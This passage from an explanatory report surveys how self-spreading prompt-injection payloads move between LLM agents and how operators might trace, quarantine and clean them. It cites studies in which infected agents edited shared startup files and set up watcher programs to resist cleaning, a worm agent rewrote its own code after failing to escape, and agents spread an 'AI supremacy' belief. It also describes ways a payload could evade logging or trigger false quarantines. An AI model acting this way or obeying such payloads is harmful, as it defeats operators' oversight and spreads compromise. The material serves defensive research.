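During an outbreak, warning everyone whose agent has read the payload is more urgent than finding one agent's owner. Vendors' logs suit this purpose well because, unlike a list of contacts, they can help distinguish exposed agents from infected ones. An agent is exposed if the payload appears in its model's input, and probably infected if the model's output repeats it.

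Once somebody has a copy of the payload, its own text can serve as a marker, so nobody needs to plant one. The search can't rely on a narrow time window, since agents may have read the payload at any time over days or weeks. If a vendor has 10,000 sessions active at any moment and each lasts ten minutes, it handles about ten million sessions a week. A false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150,000 false warnings. A false warning does less harm than a false accusation, but operators would soon ignore warnings that were nearly always wrong. The search therefore needs a much stricter test, such as requiring a long stretch of identical text.

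The vendor can warn its own customers, so whoever reported the payload doesn't need to learn whose agents read it. This removes much of the privacy problem, but tracing requests could still be abused. A company could submit a paragraph from its own leaked contract as a supposed payload and infer from the number of matches whether other firms' agents had read it. Vendors would have to check that the text was a payload and tell the requester as little as possible about the results. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to authenticate, limit and record attribution requests, and the same safeguards would make sense for tracing requests.

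### What a trace reveals

Tracing individual cases across companies requires far more information than a warning system does. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to identify what a report on a hijacked agent should record. The list includes the agent's full message history, its reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory, its tool use, and its communication with other agents. For an email assistant, these records could contain private letters, draft contracts and medical appointments.

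Agents make this worse by combining information that people usually keep apart. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns about agents that work in both personal and professional contexts, and describes a startup's agent that accidentally disclosed a confidential acquisition plan in 2025. Contact records can be sensitive even without the text of any messages. If two companies' agents suddenly start exchanging dozens of documents a day, an investigator might guess that the companies are negotiating a merger.

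Removing names from a trace doesn't reliably hide the people in it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran 240 automated jobs on synthetic customer records, exported the traces in various forms, and tried to identify the customer from 32 candidates. After software removed patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, a matching program still identified the customer in 225 cases, because encoded copies of the identifiers survived elsewhere in the trace, for example inside notifications.

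Two other methods brought that figure to zero. One replaced each identifier with a pseudonym that changed from run to run. The other left out the records and reported only comparisons, for example that none of the rows belonged to the requested customer. Both kept enough information for a diagnostic program to repair all 210 faulty jobs. A second program, which the researchers wrote separately, repaired all 42 of its test cases with pseudonyms and 39 with comparisons. But the zero applied only to the kinds of identifier the matching program looked for. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could still identify the customer in 97 of the 240 cases, until the researchers also removed certain counts.

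Reporting comparisons would suit outbreak tracing, because a company could state that its agent read a known payload at 10:05 and sent a copy at 10:06 without showing the rest of the message. Pseudonyms that change with every run would work less well, because tracers need to recognise the same agent or document from one run to the next. With either method, companies would need to be careful about reporting message counts, since the number of messages between two agents could identify a business partner, much as row counts identified customers.

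Disclosure rules can attract attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force it to publish confidential details in an incident report. They suggest that operators disclose only a small part of the evidence they keep, and that public reports use broad categories instead of narrative text.

### How phones traced contacts without a central list

Public health faced a similar conflict during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Google and Apple released a system that let phones warn people of exposure without telling any authority whom they had met. Each phone broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. Users who tested positive could choose to upload the keys from which other phones could work out their recent codes. Every phone regularly downloaded the published keys, checked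 the resulting codes against its stored list, and warned its owner if it found a close enough contact. The server held the keys of infected users but no record of who had received their codes.

England and Wales used this system in the NHS COVID-19 app. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the app's first year. At its peak, contact tracing was active on 13.9 million phones, equivalent to 29% of people over 16. Between 40% and 55% of users who tested positive agreed to trigger warnings, and the app sent about 7 million warnings, usually within four hours. Kendall and colleagues estimate that these prevented about 1 million cases, with a plausible range of 450,000 to 1.4 million, and 9,600 deaths.

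This design covers a contact only if both phones have the app. If users mixed at random with everyone else, 29% uptake would cover only about 8% of contacts (0.29 × 0.29). With about half of infected users agreeing to share, about 4% of contacts would lead to a warning. The real share was probably higher, because app users tended to cluster together.

The app also shows the trade-off between sensitivity and the public's patience with warnings. In October 2020, its managers lowered the risk threshold, which produced 2.9 times as many warnings per case and raised the estimated share of cases prevented by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. But in the summer of 2021, a surge in warnings drew hostile press coverage of a "pingdemic", and the number of users fell.

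Protecting privacy made the effect harder to measure. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals, so they had to estimate how much people reduced their contacts after a warning. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) similarly combined server data with a range of plausible assumptions.

### Would exposure codes work for agents?

Agents that message each other directly could copy phone-based contact tracing. Each message would carry a fresh random code, and the receiving agent's software would store it. When an operator found an infected agent, it would publish the codes from every message the agent had sent since its infection. Other operators would then check their own lists for those codes. Phones sent warnings within hours, but agents' software could check for new codes every few seconds. If an exploit took two minutes to pass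 from one agent to the next, a four-hour delay would allow 120 generations of spread.

Agents also infect each other through shared documents, web pages and packages, where they don't meet and so can't exchange codes. The platform that stores a document could attach a code to each version and give it to every reader. But copying the text into another file would lose the code, and every platform where agents read things would have to cooperate.

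Contact is also a cruder measure of risk for agents than for people. An infected agent might send a thousand messages and put the payload in only ten of them. If its operator published every code, 990 of the thousand warnings would be false. A phone can't detect a virus, so it estimates risk from distance and time. Contact between agents is text, which software can check for the payload. It therefore makes more sense to publish something that identifies the payload and let each operator search its own records.

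Publishing a signature of this kind also makes participation easier. Exposure codes work only if both sides take part, while a signature needs only the receiving operator to keep records and search them. To end an outbreak, tracing still has to catch more than 1 − 1/R of new infections. If agents mix at random and the method always recognises a contact, the required share of participating agents is:

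| R | Infections to catch | Participation with exposure codes | Participation with payload signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 76% | 87% | 76% |
| 1.26 | 21% | 45% | 21% |

The advantage disappears if signatures often miss altered copies of the payload. Both systems also need someone to verify what they publish. Health authorities confirmed positive tests before phones could send warnings. Without a similar check, an attacker could publish the signature of a common email footer and cause thousands of operators to disconnect healthy agents.

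### Matching payloads without sharing logs

The simplest signature is a hash, the short code that identifies a document version in a provenance graph. An operator who finds a payload publishes its hash, and others hash the texts their agents have read and look for a match. Nobody has to share logs, and publishing the hash doesn't give other attackers a working payload. To find a payload inside a longer message, operators could hash every overlapping stretch of, say, 200 characters.

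Hashes can identify exact copies of an exploit, which do occur. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one account. But hashes miss reworded copies, and they can reveal short, predictable text, because anyone can hash a list of likely names or phone numbers and compare the results. Operators should therefore hash only the payload, not any private message around it.

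Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a signature that tolerates rewording. They designed it at Microsoft for separate services inside one company that aren't allowed to share users' prompts. The software first removes personal details from a suspicious prompt. A language model then turns the remaining text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and the software keeps only whether each number is positive, which leaves 768 bits. Finally, it keeps each bit with probability

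p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and otherwise flips it. A smaller α adds more noise and so gives more privacy. At α = 2, p is about 0.88, so about 92 of the 768 bits change. Other services compare this fingerprint with those of prompts in their own logs, treat it as a match if few enough bits differ, and report back only the number of matches.

Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield on attack prompts that a model had paraphrased. It had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older method for comparing similar texts. The F1 score combines missed and false matches and equals 1 when there are none. With much more noise (α = 0.25), BinaryShield's score fell to 0.65.

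These scores come from a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless pairs. The published precision and recall imply that about 8% of unrelated pairs matched, which is far too many for a search of ordinary logs. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more reworded copies. The test also compared whole prompts. A payload in a long email would be mixed with ordinary text, so operators would probably have to fingerprint each passage separately.

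The formal privacy guarantee is weak for whole prompts. It limits what each bit of a fingerprint reveals, but two prompts can differ in all 768 bits, so the limit for a whole prompt is the sum of the limits for each bit. At α = 2, that is 768 × 2 = 1,536, while privacy researchers usually aim for single digits. In practice, the protection comes mainly from removing personal details and from the difficulty of rebuilding a text from a noisy fingerprint. That may be enough inside one company, but it is a weaker basis for sharing fingerprints with competitors.

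Sometimes neither side can publish its list. Two companies with infected agents might want to know whether both agents had read the same document, since that could be the source. Private set intersection would let them find the items they have in common without revealing the others. One version works as follows. Company A turns each text x into a number H(x), and company B does the same with each of its texts y. A chooses a secret number a, and B chooses b. A sends B the values H(x)^a, and B raises them to the power b. B sends A the values H(y)^b, and A raises them to the power a. If x and y are the same text, the results agree, because

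(H(x)^a)^b = (H(y)^b)^a.

The companies use arithmetic that makes it impractical to recover the secret numbers, so values that don't match reveal almost nothing. This version of private set intersection finds only exact matches, and it reveals the length of each list. A dishonest company could also fill its list with guesses to learn whether the other company's agent had read a particular document. No published study appears to have used private set intersection to trace payloads between agents.

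### How long to keep the records

All these searches depend on records that still exist. The EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short to cover an attack that builds up gradually, and that the law doesn't specify how to record tool calls, memory changes or work passed between agents. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to trace a payload. The high-risk rules now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and an ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside them.

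Data-protection law, however, limits how much data organisations can keep for tracing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose, and to delete it when they no longer need it. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. That would support a targeted search for a known payload better than an unlimited archive of everything agents read. Some vendors also let business customers opt out of prompt storage, in which case the vendor would have no prompts to search.

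As a compromise, an operator could delete the full text after a few weeks but keep hashes or fingerprints for longer. A 768-bit fingerprint takes up 96 bytes, so an operator whose agents read a million passages a day would need only about 35 gigabytes to store a year of fingerprints. Fingerprints linked to an account may still count as personal data, so they would need a deletion date too. A fingerprint could show that an agent had read a payload months earlier, but not what the agent did afterwards.

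## Cutting off infected and exposed agents

After tracing a payload, an operator has to stop the affected agents from spreading it. Quarantine keeps a person at home, but an operator can block some of an agent's actions and allow others, for example by stopping its payments while still letting it answer questions. This makes containment less disruptive, but it also makes it easier to block the wrong actions.

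### What an operator can cut

| Cut | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a task | Everything that run of the agent was about to do | Other agents can read what it has already sent |
| Hold outgoing messages and actions | Anything leaving the agent | The agent keeps working and may write the payload into its own memory |
| Withdraw a tool permission | One kind of action, such as payments | The agent can pass on the payload in messages |
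| Revoke a credential, such as an access key | Every action that needs the credential | Actions that use other credentials |
| Block a target, such as a mailbox or device | All actions on that target | Infected agents act elsewhere, and healthy agents lose access |
| Freeze a shared document or memory file | Exposure of new readers | Earlier readers may already be infected |
| Disconnect a network segment | Traffic in and out of the segment | The payload spreads inside it |

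*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists measures that can stop a chain of infection even when defenders don't fully understand what triggers the payload. They include revoking credentials, segmenting networks, blocking outgoing traffic and turning off automatic forwarding.

An infected agent must not be able to undo its own isolation. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to break into computers. The researchers ran it inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a shared host. On several occasions, the agent rewrote its own code after failing to break in or copy itself. The researchers therefore enforced every barrier from outside the virtual machines, where the agent had no access. They blocked all outgoing traffic that they had not specifically allowed, and a separate program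 continuously checked the rules and restored any that had changed.

Most agent software offers much weaker controls. Zhan and colleagues compared seven frameworks and protocols. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents hand tasks to each other and ask for a task to be cancelled, but it doesn't guarantee that the task will stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver may ignore a cancellation request. The CrewAI framework has no stop command. None of the seven can find the agents that have already used a bad output.

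### Why stopping only the flagged agent fails

Suppose an infected agent has sent a payload to five others, and each adopts it with probability 0.40. By the time an alarm identifies the sender, two other agents are infected on average, and isolating only the sender leaves them in place.

Zhan and colleagues measured this effect in the smart-home service described earlier, where a planning agent gave the corrupted schedule to an assistant that answered questions and switched a desk lamp. A third agent controlled other devices without using the schedule. When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule was enough to prevent any wrong lamp commands, and all 45 answers were correct.

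If the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the schedule did not reduce the 13 wrong lamp commands the assistant sent with no response. Cutting the planner's outgoing links only reduced the number to 11. Blocking every device stopped the wrong commands but also disabled the healthy third agent. AIRLOCK stopped all 13 and left the third agent working normally.

However, AIRLOCK did worse than the simple block when the alarm came early. It froze the schedule in time in only one of five runs, so the assistant gave an average of 9 correct answers out of 45. If an operator catches a bad item before any agent has read it, the best response is to remove it.

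### How AIRLOCK responds to an alarm

To cut off agents, AIRLOCK relies on the same logs and background programs that it uses for tracing. Its underlying software, EdgeCitadel, arranges agents in a tree. When one agent hands a subtask to another, the second can use only permissions that its administrator allows and the first agent also has. An infected agent therefore can't get around its limits by starting a helper with more permissions.

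External actions, such as device commands, go through a gateway. Before each action, the gateway takes a software lock and checks the current restrictions. A containment command has to take the same lock, so an action either finishes before the command takes effect or is subject to it.

AIRLOCK's default response is full quarantine in the public-health sense, which applies to every exposed agent, whether or not the agent has adopted the payload. As soon as tracing marks an agent's run as tainted, the software pauses it and blocks everything it would send out. The software also freezes every tainted document version and pending action, and pauses any other agent that later reads something tainted.

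Full quarantine can stop a lot of useful work, so AIRLOCK also offers an "optimized cut". The operator decides which actions need protection, such as payments or device commands. The software then looks for the set of cuts that disrupts the least work while leaving no path from a tainted agent to a protected action.

### A small example of the least-cost cut

Suppose agent A is tainted. It can email customers and send work to agent B, which can make payments. A also answers questions from staff, but the operator has chosen not to protect that channel. The software has to break two paths, A → email and A → B → payments. It has five switches, each weighted by an estimate of the healthy work it would stop.

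| Switch | Links it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw A's email permission | A → email | 1 |
| Hold A's messages to B | A → B | 2 |
| Pause B | B → payments | 6 |
| Pause A | A → email and A → B | 8 |
| Block all payments | B → payments | 10 |

Pausing A would break both paths at a cost of 8. Withdrawing A's email permission and holding its messages to B would also break both paths, at a cost of 3, and A could keep answering staff.

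Now suppose A has already sent B a message that will arrive in 0.3 seconds. The software allows 0.05 seconds for planning and, by default, 0.4 seconds for a command to take effect. It counts a switch as removing a link only if

t_now + 0.05 + 0.4 < d,

where d is the earliest time, in seconds, at which something could pass along that link. Holding A's messages is too slow, and so is pausing A. If no email or payment is due for several seconds, the cheapest solution is to withdraw A's email permission and pause B, at a cost of 7. The message reaches B, but B can't act on it.

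Finding the least disruptive set of switches can be very hard if one switch removes links belonging to several agents. Usually, though, each switch affects the links of a single agent or target, and stronger switches block everything that weaker ones do. For example, pausing an agent blocks everything that withdrawing its permissions would block. The problem is then a minimum cut, a standard problem in network theory, which AIRLOCK solved in about 0.03 milliseconds. Building the graph took longer, and the whole calculation took about a tenth of a second.

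Agents keep working while the commands travel, so the payload may get past the planned cut before it is complete. AIRLOCK therefore places temporary holds around everything the tainted agents could reach. It then waits until each computer has confirmed its commands and the central coordinator has read that computer's log up to the confirmation. If no path to a protected action remains, AIRLOCK recalculates the minimum cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted agent can carry out a protected action after that point. In their main tests, AIRLOCK usually reached that point 0.18 seconds after the alarm, and within 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten.

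### How much work each response saved

Zhan and colleagues compared AIRLOCK with the controls in A2A and in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran the same workflows on each, with seven agents and one faulty output, and counted a run as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alarm. They also measured how much of the healthy work at risk was finished without being redone.

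| Response | Clean runs | Median healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the flagged agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

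When cancelling the flagged agent failed to prevent harm, the harmful actions came from agents that had read its output before the alarm. Returning to a checkpoint worked, but the agents had to redo 111 tasks and repeat 25 outside actions. Repeating an action that controls a lamp may be harmless, but repeating a payment could be expensive.

AIRLOCK clearly did better than the other systems, but the gap between 83% and 100% is less convincing. In matched pairs of runs, the optimized cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). It also required about twice as many control messages in a separate set of tests.

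The optimized cut did much better than full quarantine when the fault kept spreading. In ten runs of one workflow, every tainted task took extra actions and started new tasks, the closest these tests came to a self-replicating payload. Both kept all ten runs clean, but full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the optimized cut kept all of it.

In a further experiment with real lamps and real language models, a group of agents read a shared calendar and prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby. The researchers ran the system 161 times with six combinations of open and commercial models. Some runs had no fault. In the others, the researchers corrupted a booking, and the model that read it always accepted it. Without containment, the agents wrongly changed lamps and posted announcements, including 75 times in 20 runs with models other than Qwen, the most-used model.

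Neither AIRLOCK response allowed any wrong action after the alarm. Under full quarantine, the assistant answered none of the six questions users asked in each run. With the optimized cut, it answered five correctly, and the sixth was about the affected room. According to the smart-home system's own records, none of the 704 lamp commands AIRLOCK held back reached a lamp.

### How far the results apply to a spreading payload

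The comparisons began with an alarm that correctly identified the faulty output. In the early-alarm cases, the alarm came about 0.9 seconds after the fault appeared. A canary network would raise it much later, after about eight minutes and 200 infections in the earlier example with 400 canaries. By then, taint could cover most of the system, and full quarantine would stop much more than 17% of the healthy work.

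AIRLOCK's own alarms caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test. They go off when an agent exceeds its permissions or its limits on time and resources, so a payload that spreads through messages the agent is allowed to send would not trigger them.

The design also depends on the controller seeing every message and action, and on nobody trying to evade it. Zhan and colleagues include prompt injections among the faults they consider, but exclude agents that attack the containment system. A payload's author could tell infected agents to use an unrecorded channel or to send so many messages that the logs fall behind.

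Overload made the system fail in the 63-agent stress test even without an attacker. Across set-ups with 16, 32 and 63 simulated sites, only one of 22 runs stayed clean after the alarm, and it had 16 sites. In total, 79 tainted actions reached protected targets after the alarm. In the six 63-site runs, the logs lagged by 52 to 91 seconds. The delay came from reading the logs, since choosing the cuts took less than half a second and carrying them out took about 40 milliseconds. The software never wrongly declared the fault contained, though, so it didn't lift any holds too early.

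Most of the controlled tests used scripted workers instead of language models. The workers followed fixed plans, and every worker that received bad data passed on its effects. This makes the comparisons fair, but real agents are less predictable. They might ignore a payload, reword it, or abandon a task when the software blocks one of their tools. With real agents, the amount of work kept could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests.

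The software also estimated poorly how much computing work each cut would lose. Its estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the actual losses, where 1 would mean they ranked the cuts perfectly. For example, it counted almost no loss from revoking an idle agent's credentials, even if the agent had work planned for later. A revised estimate raised the correlation to 0.7 in an offline check. Poor estimates don't make the cut less safe, but they can make it stop more work than necessary.

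The optimized cut guards protected actions but not other agents, which is its most important limitation for outbreaks. In the test with the corrupted schedule, it stopped the lamp commands but let the assistant send users an average of 33 to 36 answers based on the bad data. If the fault had been a payload and other agents had read those answers, the payload could have continued to spread.

When a payload can replicate itself, the operator's protected actions would therefore have to include every message that another agent might read. The optimized cut would then probably keep less work running, since most agents communicate with others. It could still allow some tasks, such as reading files or drafting a report that a person will check.

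### Barriers that need no alarm

Cutting off agents after an alarm depends on noticing the outbreak in time. A sandbox, which runs an agent's tools in a closed-off environment, doesn't depend on an alarm. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped all nine versions of the worm that Zhang and colleagues tried on four models, because anything the agent wrote to its settings file stayed in a temporary container and disappeared when the session ended.

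Warnings in the agent's own instructions helped much less. Zhang and colleagues collected three sets of safety rules from OpenClaw users and added them to the agents' files. The attack's success rate fell from 65% without rules to 55%, 53% and 37% as the rules became more specific. The strictest set told the agent never to change its settings files at the request of a message or web page. The rules usually failed because the model read the rule and the payload in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the one with more concrete steps. With five contacts per cycle, a drop from 65% to 37% would extend the deadline for removing an infected agent from 0.31 to 0.54 of a cycle.

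Few people seem to use the sandbox. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined OpenClaw configuration files that users had published on GitHub. None of the 36 backups of configurations that people had run enabled the sandbox, nor did any of the 14 active deployments. Of the 36 backups, 29 required authentication, which controls who can contact the agent but doesn't help when a payload arrives in an approved conversation. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and with only 36 backups, the true share using the sandbox could be as high as about 10%. Still, the results suggest that operators can't count on other people's agents having a sandbox.

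Faulty controls may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found 14 bug reports about OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one case, a user who permanently approved a harmless command also approved the program that runs all commands. Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default, so operators have to choose to remove it.

A sandbox wouldn't stop every payload. An email assistant that quotes a message in its reply can pass on a payload without changing any settings, probably even from inside a sandbox that allows it to send email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes additional barriers, including sealing important settings files against changes and preventing free-form summaries from entering trusted memory. Another barrier limits risky actions after an agent has read untrusted content. This is like a brief, partial quarantine after every possible exposure,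 and no alarm has to trigger it. But it would hinder an agent whose job is to read invoices and pay them.

Standing barriers are therefore the best protection against fast payloads, while cuts made after an alarm are useful for carriers that the barriers have to leave open. The barriers also reduce how much an operator has to quarantine, because an agent that can't change its settings is more likely to lose the payload when its session ends.

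### What quarantine costs

Whether to quarantine an exposed agent depends on how likely it is to be infected. If p is that probability, H is the harm the agent would do if left connected, and C is the value of the work lost, quarantine is worthwhile when

p × H > C.

In the earlier tracing example, only 16 of the 625 agents in the newest generation were infected, so p was about 2.6%. Pausing all 625 would make sense only if the harm from one infected agent (H) was more than 39 times the loss from pausing one agent (C). H could easily be that large in a growing outbreak, because it includes the harm done by every agent that the infected one later infects. If H is smaller, the operator can reduce C by holding the agents' messages to other agents instead of stopping all their work.

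Security measures can also make agents work together less well. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) tested ways of stopping malicious instructions from spreading between agents. The defences reduced the spread but tended to make agents less cooperative. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the 2025 paper's term, "multi-agent security tax", for this trade-off.

Some defences reduce cooperation more than others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the experiment, which simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents. In some runs, every agent received a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a malicious message. Without a defence, the system avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs, and agents accepted 87.1% of unusual but harmless requests. When the false memory also included warning other agents, those figures were 90.0% and 87.6%, so this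 vaccine didn't reduce cooperation. The experiment didn't test quarantine, which would reduce cooperation more directly because a paused agent can't cooperate at all.

Quarantine also makes false alarms more disruptive. A false alarm does little harm if the operator blocks only the suspect message, but tracing extends the response to every agent that used it. The optimized cut can limit this damage. In Zhan and colleagues' test on three coding agents, AIRLOCK only observed. For each of the three faulty notes, it selected a hold on a single pending post to the shared board, which would have delayed one publication and left the agents working. Temporary holds are better while an alarm is unconfirmed, since AIRLOCK can lift a hold but can't restore a revoked credential.

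An attacker could also provoke a quarantine without infecting any agents, because AIRLOCK taints agents that have been exposed. Posting a known payload on a page that all of a company's agents read could be enough to make the software pause them all, and the company could lose its service even if its models ignored the payload.

No published study appears to have tested this attack on agent quarantine, but researchers have tested a similar one on safety filters. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short, harmless-looking strings that would make a filter reject legitimate requests. With full access to the filter model Llama Guard 3, they found strings of about 30 characters that blocked more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker had to insert the string into each request, for instance by tampering with the user's software. Putting it on a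 shared page that agents read automatically would be easier.

Attackers can also overload a filter. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes text that traps a safety model in long chains of reasoning, which made responses up to 148 times slower. One poisoned document could slow down other agents that use the same filter. When the filter runs out of time, it can either let actions through, which removes the protection, or block them, which stops the service. AIRLOCK blocks them and keeps its holds in place when it can't confirm that an outbreak is contained.

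Operators can reduce the damage from a provoked quarantine by freezing the page first and pausing only those readers that have copied its text or behaved unusually. But this slows the quarantine, and a payload that rewrites itself might escape the check for copying. Operators can also limit how many agents the software can pause without a person's approval. With a limit of a tenth of all agents, most of the service would survive a false outbreak, but in a real one that had already spread further, the remaining infected agents would stay connected until someone responded.

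## Cleaning agents and releasing them

Before reconnecting an infected agent, an operator has to clean it and find evidence that the cleaning worked. Doctors can release many patients after a set number of days because by then the immune system has cleared the infection. A paused agent has no such process, so after a month in quarantine its files still contain the payload, and its model is as likely to follow the payload's instructions as on the first day.

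### What a restart leaves behind

A restart clears the current conversation but not the agent's files, and a payload can sit in many of them. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* lists identity files, long-term memory, daily notes, scheduled task lists, scripts, cached summaries and shared message logs. An automated search of the source code of three open-source agent frameworks found 31 places that an agent can write to and its model later reads, with 8 to 12 in each framework. An operator who restores only the main settings file could miss most of them.

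A store that several agents read can act as a reservoir and reinfect them after cleaning, so infections can continue even when R is below 1. Suppose an operator cleans every agent but overlooks a poisoned page that 200 agents read each day. If each agent has a 5% chance per day of adopting the payload, the page causes about 10 new infections a day. At R = 0.5, each of these leads to an average of two infections, including the first, so about 20 agents a day become infected for as long as the page stays up.

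Unlike most people who recovered from smallpox, a cleaned agent also gains no immunity, because it is restored with the same model and settings as before. If the operator cleans and reconnects 90 of 100 infected agents while the other 10 keep working, the infection soon returns. With five contacts per infected agent per cycle and an adoption probability of 0.40, about 28 agents are infected after one cycle and 68 after two. The operator should therefore keep cleaned agents disconnected until all the others are clean.

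### Payloads in the identity file

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that make an agent pass them on to other agents. Some payloads spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the view that AI should rule over humans. Others made agents advertise a cryptocurrency or delete files, for example. The researchers produced the payloads by having a language model rewrite the most successful versions over several generations.

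In the first of two settings, six coding agents shared a workspace. One began infected with an idea and could only send messages, while the other five had programming tasks. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

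Some infected agents made cleaning harder by adding lines to a shared startup file so that the slogan would reappear whenever an agent opened a command line. One wrote in its notes that it had set up a program to watch over such files. An operator who restored the startup file while these agents were still running might find it altered again.

The second setting tested whether a payload could survive when agents forgot their conversations. Two agents on separate computers exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation but kept the files, and paired each newly infected agent with fresh ones. As in OpenClaw, every agent had an identity file that the software loaded into the model's instructions at the start of each session, and the agent could edit this file. The researchers recorded where infected agents had stored the payload and what happened when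 they met a new agent:

| Where the agent kept the payload | Share of attempts | New agent infected | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 96% of successful transmissions came from agents that had stored the payload in their identity files. Agents that had stored it elsewhere often overlooked it or ignored the instruction to spread it. Cleaning only the identity file would slow an outbreak without ending it. With five contacts per cycle, an agent with the payload in its identity file would infect another about every 0.36 cycles, and an agent with the payload in a different file would do so about every 1.2 cycles. Payloads in general probably spread more slowly, because the researchers had selected the ones that spread best.

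*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports that models obeyed payloads more often when the software loaded them as part of the user's request, as it does with scheduled task lists, than when it loaded them as background instructions, as it does with identity files. This seems to conflict with the findings of Papadopoulos and colleagues on which files matter most, but they compared the identity file with files that an agent had to open itself. Both results suggest that an operator should start with whatever the software loads automatically.

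In a further test, the researchers wiped the memory file and everything else except the identity file after every handover. All four of the payloads that made agents do something were still spreading after 20 handovers. Each generation had 20 attempts to pass the payload on, so a chain could continue even if most attempts failed. Still, an operator who wiped everything but the identity file would have gained very little.

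Two of the four payloads changed as they spread, and some of the new versions infected agents more easily than the originals. In one version, an agent had credited the text to a named colleague, which made it look more legitimate. In others, agents had softened the wording. A search for the original text could miss these versions, so it is safer to compare the whole identity file with a trusted copy and investigate every difference.

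Models responded very differently. When the researchers placed a payload in the identity file of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent refused to follow it, removed it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had resisted the AI supremacy payload in the coding team. An operator could therefore move cleaned agents to a more resistant model, but should first test that model against the payload that infected them.

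Public pages may be weaker reservoirs than an agent's own files. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts on the agent network Moltbook up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 that tried to get readers to pass something on. In the clearest case, seven accounts that posted in sync wrote most of the messages. A few other agents followed the instructions, but activity died out when the seven stopped, and there was no sign that those agents had spread the payload to others. However, a company handbook that every agent reads at the start of a session stays in view longer than a post on a busy site.

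### Records that agents go on obeying

Deleting a payload from an agent's memory can be hard. When a newer fact contradicts an older one, many memory systems mark the older one as invalid but keep it, which is useful for audits. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether agents stop acting on such records.

One study gave five memory systems pairs of contradictory company policies. For example, an old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors, and its replacement banned this. An agent then received an ordinary question about the subject, looked up the relevant records and chose an action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each combination.

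Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter for expired records switched off returned the invalid policy every time and ranked it above the valid one. Agents given only the text of the two policies, without the mark showing which one was invalid, took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%. The rate fell to zero when the software withheld invalid records from the agents.

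Most of the test records were outdated policies, not attacks. The record most like a payload was a stored instruction to grant someone access, which agents followed in 115 of 180 trials (64%). This is only one scenario, but it suggests that marking a payload invalid doesn't reliably stop agents from following it.

A filter alone doesn't solve the problem either, because it can miss the notes agents write about what they have done. In one experiment, agents that had made the unsafe choice recorded it as a new entry in a store that fresh agents then used. The filter hid the invalid policy but not these notes, which the system treated as current. Among the fresh agents, 72% made the unsafe choice at the first step and 83% at the third. When the notes instead went through Graphiti's usual processing, which discarded most of them, the rates were 8% and 13%. The way a memory system handles agents'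 notes therefore partly determines how much of a payload's influence survives.

### Rebuilding the agent

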